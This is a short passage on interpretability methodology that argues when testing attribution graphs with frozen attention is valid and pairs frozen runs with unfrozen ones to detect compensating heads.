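There is still a good argument for testing with attention frozen. Researchers use an attribution graph to make a conditional claim, that features affect each other in a certain way given where the heads attended. Letting the attention patterns change also tests a second claim, that the patterns would have stayed the same, which the researchers never made. If the test fails, the result doesn't show which claim was wrong. Experimenters in other fields hold conditions constant for the same reason.

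The argument holds for indirect effects. When Ameisen and colleagues suppress one group of features and a group two steps later responds as predicted, they learn something about the model's MLPs that attention could have obscured. The argument doesn't extend to direct edges, which the frozen experiment confirms almost automatically, or to claims about what the intact model would do if someone removed a feature.

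The frozen run is most useful alongside an unfrozen one. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues took the difference between the two as a sign that other heads were compensating.
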